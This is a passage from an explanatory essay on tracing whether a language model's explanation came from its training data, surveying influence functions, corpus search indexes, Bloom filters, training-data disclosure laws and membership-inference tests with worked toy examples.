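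Bae and colleagues found that the estimates closely match how the finished model would change if one nudged it away from a document while keeping its weights and other predictions about the same. They regard this as an accurate answer to a different question. The estimates can still help to find suspicious documents, but they don't answer the original question of whether a model would have explained ice correctly without a certain page in its training data.

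The method can also miss a relevant passage because of the order of its phrases. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For an answer to "Why does ice float?", the method might therefore assign almost no influence to a page that describes the open lattice before it says that ice floats.

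In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of influence functions using models trained with and without the relevant text. For facts such as the capital of a country, they deleted every sentence they could find that named both the country and the city, plus sentences naming only one of them if that name was fairly rare. They then took the facts that only the model trained on the full text had learned, and checked whether influence functions pointed to sentences containing both names. At best, 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained both names for a model trained on a general collection, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. With one of the better versions, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model contained just one of the names. These sentences may have helped the model, but they would not count as the source of the fact. The models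 were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

Of the 3,221 facts with reasonable support in Wikipedia, the full model answered correctly on 20.5%, or about 660. Retraining it without the relevant sentences eliminated only 261 of these correct answers. The others may have survived because the search missed some sentences, or because related facts were enough to guess the answer on a multiple-choice test. Either way, finding a sentence that states a fact is weak evidence that the model needed that sentence to answer correctly.

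### Facts and procedures

The best-known attempt to separate recitation from reasoning in this way is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). The study used two models in Cohere's Command R series, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. For every question, the researchers ranked the same 5 million pre-training documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their estimated influence on the model's full answer, including its written steps. They then looked for the answer in the 500 top-ranked documents.

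| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For the slope questions, a document giving the method in code or as a formula was among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from many examples rather than retrieving answers.

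One weak point is that an answer can't rank highly if it isn't among the 5 million documents. Ruis and colleagues checked a subset for answers and found at least one intermediate step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. For the slope and equation problems, they found just three steps in total. The larger model had only slope and equation problems, so its zero may reflect the sample more than how the model reasons. The evidence that a document has similar influence on similar questions doesn't have this problem, and the pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. I would put more weight on that result than on the table.

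Ruis and colleagues also left out post-training, the stage that contains the most worked answers. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to finetuning data and found that difficult mathematics examples helped with code, while easy code examples helped with mathematics. This fits the idea that models learn methods they can use elsewhere. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) tested the idea more directly by finetuning models on newly invented programs and asking them to work out what the programs would do. Besides the instructions themselves, the models needed training that taught them to connect instructions with their results. A document that describes a procedure may therefore contribute little without other documents that show it in use.

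None of these studies traced an explanation like the one for why ice floats. That stock explanation may resemble a fact, since a model can learn it whole from pages that state it. Explaining why solid silicon floats is more like the slope problems, because the model has to apply a familiar pattern to a different case.

### An explanation found in thousands of documents

Why ice floats is a standard school question, so thousands of pages in a large corpus probably explain it. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each page would count as unnecessary under the counterfactual test. Yet the model may have learned the whole explanation from these pages together.

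Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this effect by finetuning 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Some answers occurred once, while others came in just five versions that differed by a word or so. Training on an answer with near-duplicates had only about a third as much effect on the model's loss for that answer as training on a unique one. But the models reproduced the duplicated answers far more closely, with an average similarity to the original of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.07 for the unique answers.

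A more useful clue was the gap in influence between the most influential text and the next. For unique answers, the top text had about nine times the influence of the second, but for answers with near-duplicates it had only 1.3 times as much. A small gap suggests that a group of similar texts is responsible for the answer.

Influence functions also find a smaller share of the right documents when there are more of them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) finetuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. With one document per fact, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues had used found the right document 70% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found 45% of them, and another method fell from about 90% to under 10%. Much of the problem came from averaging over whole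 documents when only a few words carried the fact. Counting only the highest-scoring tokens and using a different loss raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. Ordinary keyword search did well throughout, but the invented facts were easy to look up because they contained distinctive names, which pages about ice don't have.

Removing the whole group at once avoids the problem of shared credit but may also remove facts the model needs to construct an explanation. Removing every page that explains why ice floats, for example, would also remove many of the pages that describe ice's lattice and density. If a model trained on the remaining pages failed to explain why ice floats, it might have lacked either an explanation to recite or the facts to construct one. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to delete only the passages that join the facts into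 an explanation, in every wording and language, and keep separate statements of the facts, like the three sentences of D. A model that still explained why ice floats after such a deletion would have made the connection itself.

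## What closed training data prevents

Counting matches, searching by meaning and retraining without a page all require the training data. For Claude, GPT and Gemini, only the developers have it. Someone outside these companies who wants to know whether a model recited its explanation of why ice floats can't even count how often a phrase from the explanation occurs in the data. A count of zero would suggest a very different origin from a count of a hundred thousand.

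An outsider can't rule out that an explanation paraphrases a training text, because that requires comparing it with every passage the model trained on, in every language and at every stage. Confirming that a particular text was absent is just as hard. If a model recites several paragraphs of an obscure article, it almost certainly trained on a copy, but no behaviour is equally strong evidence that a text was absent, since models train on many texts they can't recite. Even with unlimited computing power, an outsider couldn't retrain the model with one page removed, because they would need the rest of the training data.

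Downloadable weights let anyone calculate the probability a model assigns to a sentence, or the gradient that an influence function needs. But an influence function also needs documents to compare with the sentence, and nobody outside the company that trained the model knows which documents it used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. This secrecy is a major reason researchers try to infer from a model's probabilities whether it trained on a text, or test models on problems newer than their training data.

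### Why an empty web search shows little

An outsider can still search the web for sentence A. If a page contains it word for word and is older than the training cutoff, the model could have been trained on that page. But the site may have blocked the developer's crawler, or the developer may have filtered the page out, as Ai2 did with most of the web pages it started with for Olmo 3. If the page is newer than the model, someone may have posted the model's answer online.

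Finding no copy of an explanation is much weaker evidence than finding one, because a lot of training text was never on the public web. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, developers license text from publishers and online platforms, train on conversations with their own products, pay people to write new examples and generate synthetic text. An explanation of why ice floats might be in a licensed chemistry textbook, an answer that a physics graduate wrote for a data company, or a chat where a teacher pasted in a worksheet. Another model might have rewritten it from a web page that is easy to find but shares none of its wording. The model may even have trained on an explanation it wrote itself during reinforcement learning, which no public corpus would contain.

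### Searching 83 terabytes of web text

The largest search of this kind, *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers 83 terabytes of web text. A suffix array for that much text would be several times larger than the text, so the system uses a more compact structure called an FM-index, which takes up 44% as much space as the text, or about 37 terabytes.

The toy corpus from earlier, "ice floats on water and oil floats on water too", shows how it works. The rows are in the same alphabetical order as before, but this table also gives the word that comes just before each suffix:

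| Row | Word before | Suffix begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | water | and oil… |
| 2 | ice | floats on water and… |
| 3 | oil | floats on water too |
| 4 | (start of text) | ice floats… |
| 5 | and | oil floats… |
| 6 | floats | on water and… |
| 7 | floats | on water too |
| 8 | water | too |
| 9 | on | water and… |
| 10 | on | water too |

The FM-index stores the middle column and the number of rows that begin with each word. It relies on the fact that the occurrences of any word appear in the same order in the middle column as they do at the start of the sorted rows. For example, the second "on" in the middle column is the same "on" that begins the second "on" row.

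A search for "floats on water" starts with the last word and works backwards. "Water" begins rows 9 and 10, and the word before it is "on" in both. These are the first and second "on" in the column, so "on water" begins the first two rows that start with "on", which are rows 6 and 7. The word before "on water" is "floats" in both rows. These are the first and second "floats" in the column, so "floats on water" begins rows 2 and 3. The phrase therefore occurs twice, as the binary search also found.

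Following the column backwards also recovers the original text, so the system doesn't need a separate copy. It saves more space by giving common characters shorter codes and storing only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, but this makes searches slower. In tests on an earlier 46-terabyte version, Xu and colleagues could count strings of up to ten characters in under 0.4 seconds, but strings of 1,000 characters took 8 seconds in one collection and 25 in another.

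The real system works on characters (strictly, bytes) instead of words, so a search can begin or end in the middle of a word, but it still finds only exact matches. To check benchmark questions, Xu and colleagues take a 50-character string starting at each word and calculate what share of these strings occur in the corpus. They call a question clean if the share is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between. If A were the only text about ice on the web, three of the six strings in A′ would match, so A′ would be suspicious. The version with scattered edits would have no matches and count as clean.

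With the larger index, Xu and colleagues report contamination of up to 74.2% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A developer who trains on web crawls without careful filtering will therefore probably include many of these problems, but this doesn't show that any particular closed model trained on them. The index also covers only part of the public web, since Xu and colleagues put all of Common Crawl at about 1,000 terabytes.

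### Scoring a text against the web

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, used a web corpus to measure how original a text's wording is. Their score, the Creativity Index, starts from the share of words in a text that are not part of any matching run of at least L words. They calculate this share, called L-uniqueness, for a range of values of L and add up the results:

Creativity Index = Σ uniqueness(text, L)

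Suppose again that the corpus contains A and nothing else about ice. Eleven consecutive words of the fourteen in A′ match A, so the uniqueness of A′ is 3/14, or 0.21, for every L from 5 to 11. For L = 12 nothing matches, and its uniqueness is 1. The eight values add up to 2.5 out of 8. B would score the full 8 because it shares no run of words with A. The version with scattered edits would also score 8, because its longest matching run is four words.

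Lu and colleagues can also count near matches to catch edited copies. They compare the vectors of the words in two phrases and measure how far one set would have to move to become the other. When they compared fiction by people with fiction by an OLMo assistant at L = 11, the human text was more original by 3.7% with only exact matches counted, and by 16.3% with near matches counted too. Some of the model's long runs that looked new were therefore close to existing phrases.

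Across novels, poems and speeches, professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than the models, which included ChatGPT and Llama 2. The models are now several generations old, and none of the tasks asked for an explanation. The reference corpus was RedPajama, not ChatGPT's training data. Lu and colleagues warn that the score may exaggerate the originality of closed models, whose private training data is missing from the corpus.

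The problem was worse for GPT-4, whose knowledge extended two years past RedPajama's cutoff. Lu and colleagues had three newer open-weight models continue 150,000 sentences, and used their output as the reference corpus. Human fiction scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4's. This suggests GPT-4 writes more like other models than professional novelists do, possibly because all these models trained on similar text. But finding one of GPT-4's sentences in another model's output wouldn't show that the sentence was in either model's training data.

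### What developers report

Developers can search their own data, and some describe how they do it, as OpenAI did with its 50-character check for GPT-4. Outsiders rarely learn enough to judge the results. None of the 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. The matching rule also matters, because methods based on shared wording miss most semantic duplicates. Even a full report on overlap would cover only benchmark questions, so it wouldn't help someone trace an explanation of ice.

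The Index also scored companies on five properties of their training data: size, languages, subjects, whether a third party has direct access, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to replicate the data. The average was 15%, and eight companies scored zero. Companies did better on how they acquired their data, averaging 31%, but only IBM named the sources of its licensed text. IBM met every criterion in both categories, so secrecy is partly a choice, although its Granite model wasn't competing with the strongest models of the time. This December 2025 edition covers models such as o3 and Claude 4, which their developers have since replaced.

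### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, covering every stage from pre-training to post-training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. The requirements are looser for licensed text. Developers give the total size only as one of three broad ranges and don't have to list individual works. The AI Office, which enforces the rules, doesn't check whether a developer used a specific text.

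A complete summary would therefore not let anyone look up an explanation, but it could narrow the search. If the summary lists a site with a well-known page about ice, the model probably trained on something from that site, though perhaps not on that page. The Commission also recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain. This disclosure is voluntary and also concerns whole websites.

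So far developers have published less than the template asks for. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin reviewed the summaries in August 2026. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had said which websites it crawled. Most mentioned well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but not which version. The version would be especially useful because anyone could then search that crawl for an explanation. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August and sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so later summaries may be more detailed.

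California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system, covering twelve topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a summary may reveal where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Someone trying to trace a model's explanation could at best use the summary to learn where else to look for it.

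xAI is suing to overturn the law. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, by the law firm Jones Walker, points out that this ruling didn't settle whether the law is constitutional. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

Lawsuits can go further than either law, because a court can order a company to give the other side information about its training data, or access to the data itself, which an expert could then search for a particular passage. But only the parties to a case can ask for this, and the material usually stays confidential, so a member of the public has little chance of learning whether the passage was there. Disclosure can also be incomplete. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training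 data. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used only nine.

### Why developers keep their data secret

Good training data is expensive to find and prepare, and a competitor could copy it for almost nothing. xAI argues in its lawsuit that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The concern is reasonable, and the European Commission designed its template partly to protect trade secrets.

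Developers don't have the right to publish some of their training data. A licence to train on a publisher's books probably doesn't include permission to put them online, and releasing users' conversations could expose private information. Copyright claims give developers another reason for secrecy, since a list of the works they trained on could be used as evidence against them. That reason deserves less sympathy if the developer had no right to use the works, but some of these legal questions are still open, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise any developer to say little.

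### A lookup that doesn't release the text

Most of these are reasons not to publish the text itself. A developer could instead let people check whether a given string is in the data. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) shows how to do this with a Bloom filter, a compact record of which strings a collection contains.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To record a string, the computer runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. With three hash functions, a string might set bits 3, 8 and 17. To look up a string, the computer calculates its positions and checks the bits. If any bit is 0, the string was never recorded. If all are 1, it probably was, but other strings may have set those bits.

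With m bits, k hash functions and n recorded strings, the standard estimate of the false-positive rate is

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

Recording the collection sets a bit kn times, at an effectively random position each time. The probability that a particular bit is still 0 afterwards is about e^(−kn/m), so the expression in brackets is the share of bits that are 1. A false positive occurs when all k bits for a new string are already 1. Marone and Van Durme used about 14 bits per string for the Pile. With ten hash functions, for example, the formula gives (1 − e^(−10/14))^10, or about 0.0012, close to their chosen rate of 1 in 1,000.

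A filter that recorded 50-character strings from the Pile took up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the text. Several matches in a row are much stronger evidence that a passage is in the Pile than a single match. Newspaper articles from 2023, three years after the Pile was complete, produced only isolated matches. One was a real coincidence, since the 50-character string, which contained the name "National Counterintelligence and Security Center", also occurs in the Pile.

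A larger corpus would also be manageable. The training text of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has about 18 trillion characters, assuming four per token. At 14 bits for every 50 characters, a filter for this text would take up roughly 640 gigabytes, compared with 32 terabytes for the infini-gram index.

To save space, Marone and Van Durme cut each document into consecutive 50-character pieces and recorded only those pieces. A lookup checks every 50-character string in the query, but it finds a match only if the query contains a whole recorded piece. This is guaranteed only when the query has at least 99 characters of copied text. Sentence A has 87, so even if a page in the training data contains it exactly, looking up the sentence alone has a 76% chance of finding it. For A′, which shares its first 68 characters with A, the chance is 38%. Looking up a whole copied paragraph avoids the problem.

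The filter can't recognise paraphrases or other similar strings, because changing one character of a string gives it unrelated positions in the filter. Apart from occasional false positives, it would find no match for B or for the version with scattered edits. It also doesn't show which document a match came from, so nobody could check whether the surrounding text contains the rest of the explanation.

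The filter hides text fairly well because it stores no words, and someone who knows one piece of a document has to guess the next 50 characters exactly to confirm them. Marone and Van Durme note that companies with closed models could in principle publish such a filter. *StarCoder* (2023) shows that one works in practice. It describes a code-writing model whose developers released a 26-gigabyte filter of the training data, which an editor extension uses to warn programmers when the model's output matches that data. But the developers also released a full search index, so they weren't trying to keep the data secret. For a company facing copyright claims, a filter that could tell authors whether their books were in the data might be almost as unwelcome as publishing a list. Outsiders would also have to trust that the company had recorded all of its data, including the licensed, synthetic and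 post-training text that they can't find anywhere else.

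## Membership inference: reading training data from a model's probabilities

Someone who can't search a model's training data may still be able to check what probability the model assigns to a given text. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts each next token in its training texts. The model should therefore assign those texts higher probabilities than similar texts it never trained on. Membership inference uses this difference to judge whether a text was in the training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members.

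*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced membership inference for machine-learning models in general. One of its tests used hospital discharge records, where merely showing that someone's record was in the data would reveal private information. This is why researchers call such tests "attacks", even when the aim is only to find leaked exam questions.

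### Four ways to score a text

The simplest score is the average loss, which is low when the model finds a text probable:

loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. With logarithms to base 2, a token with a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1, and each further halving of the probability adds 1. The table applies this to the first ten words of sentence A, counting each word as a token and using invented probabilities.

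| Token | Probability, tested model | Loss | Probability, reference model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 1/64 | 6 | 1/64 | 6 |
| floats | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| because | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| water | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| molecules | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| freeze | 1/16 | 4 | 1/64 | 6 |
| into | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| an | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| open | 1/8 | 3 | 1/64 | 6 |
| lattice | 1/2 | 1 | 1/32 | 5 |
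| Average | | 2.5 | | 3.5 |

A low loss may only mean that a text is repetitive. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) gives the example of "I love you" repeated over and over, which GPT-2 found very probable without having memorised it. One remedy is to divide the loss by the length of the text after compression with zlib, a common program that shortens files by removing repetition:

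zlib score = loss(x) / compressed length of x

If the ten words compress to 60 bytes, the score is 2.5/60, or 0.042. A repetitive text with a loss of 0.5 that compresses to 12 bytes gets the same score, so its low loss no longer makes it look like a member.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the least probable tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text will usually contain a few words the model finds very improbable, while a text from the training data is less likely to. Their score, Min-K%, is the average log probability of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

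Min-K%(x) = (1/m) × Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the m least probable tokens

Setting k to 20 worked best. In the example, 20% of ten tokens is two, and the two least likely are "Ice" and "freeze", so the score is −(6 + 4)/2 = −5. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

The fourth score compares the model with a reference model, often a smaller one, that has presumably not memorised the text:

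reference score = loss of tested model − loss of reference model

Here the difference is 2.5 − 3.5 = −1. Subtracting the second loss accounts for some texts being easy for any model to predict.

The example also shows why all four scores are hard to interpret. The two models' losses differ by 10 in total, and 7 of that comes from the words "open lattice". The tested model may predict those words well because it was trained on A, or it may be better at predicting chemistry text than the reference model and would predict them well without having seen the sentence. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, use the term "predictable non-members" for texts that a model predicts well without having trained on them. To correct for this, they subtract a multiple of the model's average uncertainty about the next token, so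 that a low loss counts for more where many continuations were plausible.

Good explanations are especially likely to be predictable even when they aren't in the training data, because their writers try to make each step follow from the last. Such explanations also tend to use common words, and *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% tends to classify unseen text made of common words as training data.

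### The model's own explanation is always probable

These scores are unreliable when applied directly to an explanation that the model has just written. A model writes by picking tokens to which it gives a fairly high probability, so its output will usually have a low loss whether it recited the explanation or worked it out. Comparing the loss with that of a reference model doesn't solve the problem, because text that a model samples from its own probabilities has, on average, a lower loss under that model than under any different one. The comparison is therefore also biased towards classifying the explanation as training data.

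*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* scored a model's own output, but only to choose which samples to check. The researchers generated three sets of 200,000 samples from GPT-2 and ranked each set by six scores, including the loss, the zlib score and comparisons with two smaller models. They took 100 of the top 1,000 samples from each of the 18 rankings. To identify copying, they searched the web for these 1,800 samples, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. Only 604 contained memorised text, though the rate was 67% for the best ranking.

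A membership test of an explanation needs a candidate source, such as a textbook passage that the model might have learned from. The passage's wording must roughly match the training text, because most scores depend on exact wording. If the model learned the explanation from one passage, testing another with the same content may find nothing.

Tests can also be too lenient about wording. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often classified non-members as members when they closely resembled one. They concluded that a test can identify a group of similar samples that a model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which of them the model was trained on. That would be a serious fault in a copyright case, but it matters less for finding out whether a model was trained on any version of an explanation.

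### Old texts against new ones

Researchers need known members and non-members to test whether a score works. Shi, Ajith and colleagues made a collection called WikiMIA for models whose training data is secret. Its members are 394 Wikipedia pages about events, written before 2017, which most language models of the time had probably trained on. Its non-members are 394 pages about events after the start of 2023, which models released before then could not have trained on.

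The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a test scores a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Min-K% averaged 0.72 on five models, against 0.67 for the plain loss. Shi, Ajith and colleagues also applied Min-K% to 100 copyrighted books, using a threshold set on books that GPT-3 was thought to have memorized and books first published in 2023. For nearly 90 of the 100, the test classified more than half of the excerpts as part of GPT-3's training data.

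Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that such results don't require a language model. Their simplest method for WikiMIA extracted the dates from each text and called the text a member if none was later than 2022. With 5% of non-members wrongly flagged, this method found 52.3% of the members, compared with 43.2% for the best published membership test. They also trained a simple classifier on which words each text contained, using 80% of the collection, and it found 94.7% of the members in the rest.

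They did the same for eight collections, and a blind method, meaning one that never consulted the tested model, won every time. Here are four of them:

| Collection | Measure | Best published membership test | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found, 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Book excerpts, known books against books from 2023 | AUC | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Scientific preprints, all earlier ones against March 2023 | Members found, 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
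| Scientific preprints, February against March 2023 | Members found, 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The last row comes from an attempt to fix the problem by choosing members and non-members only a month apart, but their vocabulary still differed. Preprints from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from the other month to contain "GPT-4" or a term linked to a March conference deadline.

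Membership tests may still detect training data, but these results show that a good score on such a collection isn't evidence that they do, since the tests may only be separating old text from new. The same doubt applies to Min-K%'s results on paraphrased text, which would otherwise matter a great deal for explanations. When Shi, Ajith and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the WikiMIA texts, the AUC of Min-K% hardly fell (from 0.76 to 0.74 on one model), although that of the zlib score dropped from 0.72 to 0.62. But a paraphrase of an article about a 2014 election is still about 2014, so Min-K% may have been separating old text from new here too, rather than detecting reworded training data.

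Researchers still use WikiMIA. In 2026, Ke and colleagues and *Gap-K%* both used it, along with other collections, to evaluate new scores.

### A fairer test: OLMo-Detect

*OLMo-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well these tests work. It uses the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is open, so the researchers could check which texts were in it (members) and which were not (non-members). The collection covers nine kinds of text from pre-training, mid-training and post-training, each with about 217,000 tokens of members and the same amount of non-members.

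Shi, Xiang and colleagues chose the non-members first, from the same sources as the training data. Some came from sets that Ai2 had held back, and others from material it had left over. For web pages, code and Stack Exchange answers, Ai2 had kept only texts above a quality threshold. Random leftovers would therefore have been worse than the training texts, and a test could have used that difference to tell them apart. The researchers avoided this by taking non-members from just below the threshold and members from just above it.

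Next they used infini-gram to remove any non-member that had at least 20% of its 13-grams in the training data. The remaining non-members had an average overlap of 5.3%.

Finally, they selected members to match the non-members in number, total length, word frequencies and, where known, dates. A blind classifier like the one that had done so well on WikiMIA then had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of text, so the words alone no longer distinguished members from non-members.

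They then ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 assistants with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Fifteen of the tests need no labelled examples. The best of these was the zlib score, one of the oldest, with an average AUC of 0.68. Min-K% reached 0.66 and the plain loss 0.65, while the average for all fifteen was 0.58. The other three tests are trained on texts labelled as members or non-members, and the best of them also reached 0.68. Its AUC fell to 0.61 when it was trained on different kinds of text from the one it was tested on.

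An AUC of 0.68 means the test ranks a random non-member above a random member about a third of the time. A few sets of mathematics problems raise this average, so it overstates how well the tests work on most kinds of text. The following figures are averages for the eight most effective tests.

| Training text | AUC |
|---|---|
| School mathematics problems with worked solutions, post-training | 0.90 |
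| School mathematics problems, mid-training | 0.88 |
| Harder mathematics problems with worked solutions, post-training | 0.74 |
| General web pages | 0.62 |
| Users' conversations with an assistant | 0.62 |
| Mathematics questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 0.61 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.57 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 |

The first three rows cover math problems from purpose-built sets. An explanation of why ice floats is more likely to have come from the sources in the last five rows, where the tests ranged from weak to useless. The collection has no Wikipedia articles, because there were no suitable non-members to compare them with.

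Shi, Xiang and colleagues don't establish why curated mathematics is so easy to detect. Mathematical content can't be the whole reason, since mathematical web pages score only 0.57. Exact repetition can't fully explain it either, because the general web pages occurred nine times each in the training data and the harder mathematics problems only 1.5 times. Rewritten versions of the problems, which a count of copies would miss, might also have made them easier to detect.

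The tests worked slightly better on larger models, but the improvement levelled off. The average AUC of the fifteen tests was 0.56 for the smallest model, 0.60 at 13 billion parameters and 0.61 at 32 billion. The main results also held for other open models. On the school mathematics problems, the tests worked even better for Olmo 3, with AUCs from 0.95 to 1.00. On web text, the AUCs for three models from other developers were within 0.04 of those for OLMo 2 models of similar size.

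To measure the effect of careless matching, the researchers made a second version of the collection with the same non-members but with members picked at random from the training data. AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib score by 0.31. Someone who tests a textbook passage against a set of recent web pages could therefore get a strong result in either direction for reasons unrelated to training.

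### Training thousands of models to test one

Weak results might only mean that researchers have been using weak tests. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, examined this by running a much more expensive one, the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. It resembles the counterfactual test described earlier, in that it requires training many models with a text and many without it. The tester records the loss on the text for every model, then asks which group the tested model's loss fits better:

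ratio = probability of this loss if the model trained on x / probability of this loss if it did not

Suppose that losses on A follow a bell curve centred on 2.4 for models trained with it and on 2.6 for models trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. A loss of 2.5, as in the table of probabilities for A, would be equally likely in both cases, so the ratio would be 1 and the test would be inconclusive. A loss of 2.2 would give a ratio of about 4.5, meaning that it is about 4.5 times as likely for a model trained with A as for one trained without it.

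Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 of them as references for each test. For models trained on their data once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Using 256 reference models instead of 128 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. The models were small by current standards, but within this setting the result suggests an upper limit on how well tests that use less compute could perform.

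Repetition made detection easier. When a model with 44 million parameters trained on half the data twice instead of all of it once, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. For a model with 140 million parameters, it rose from 0.57 after one pass through the data to 0.80 after ten. Texts from late in training were also easier to detect, and longer texts often were too. For many individual texts, however, the result could change with the order of the training data.

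Of the 1,000 texts with the highest membership scores in the study, 713 were members. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the member that the model was most likely to reproduce, someone would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the continuation. Passing a membership test therefore suggests that the model saw a text, even if it has almost no chance of reciting it.

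### Tests that need only the model's text

The companies behind the leading models generally don't reveal the probabilities that these scores require. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses only the text a model writes. The test gives the model the first half of a candidate text and asks for a continuation, usually 50 times. For each continuation it measures coverage, the share of words in the real second half that belong to runs of at least L words also found in the continuation. This is 1 minus the L-uniqueness used in the Creativity Index, with the model's continuation in place of the web corpus. The test then combines the results, for example by taking the highest. Suppose the model receives "Ice floats because water molecules freeze into" and L is 3. The real continuation has eight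 words, "an open lattice that takes up more room". If the model writes "an open lattice that occupies more space", four of the eight words are covered, so the coverage is 0.5. If it writes "a crystal that is less dense", the coverage is 0.

This test reached an AUC of 0.83 for GPT-4o in distinguishing Wikipedia articles from before 2017 from those from after March 2024. But that comparison has the same flaw as WikiMIA. Hallinan and colleagues therefore compared old and new versions of the same articles, and the AUC for GPT-4o fell to 0.55. The highest AUC for any model was 0.64, though the test still did better than the scores based on probabilities. Part of the fall probably came from removing the difference in dates. The second comparison is also harder, because a model that has learned the old version of an article may be able to continue the new one too.

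The test did better on finetuning data, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.85 for a family of assistants called Tülu. The non-members there came from instruction datasets that the developers had considered and rejected, so they may have differed from the members in style.

Coverage also can't distinguish recitation from understanding in a short scientific explanation. A model that understands why ice floats could easily continue with "an open lattice that" because those are the natural words for what happens.

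### Why a positive result is not proof

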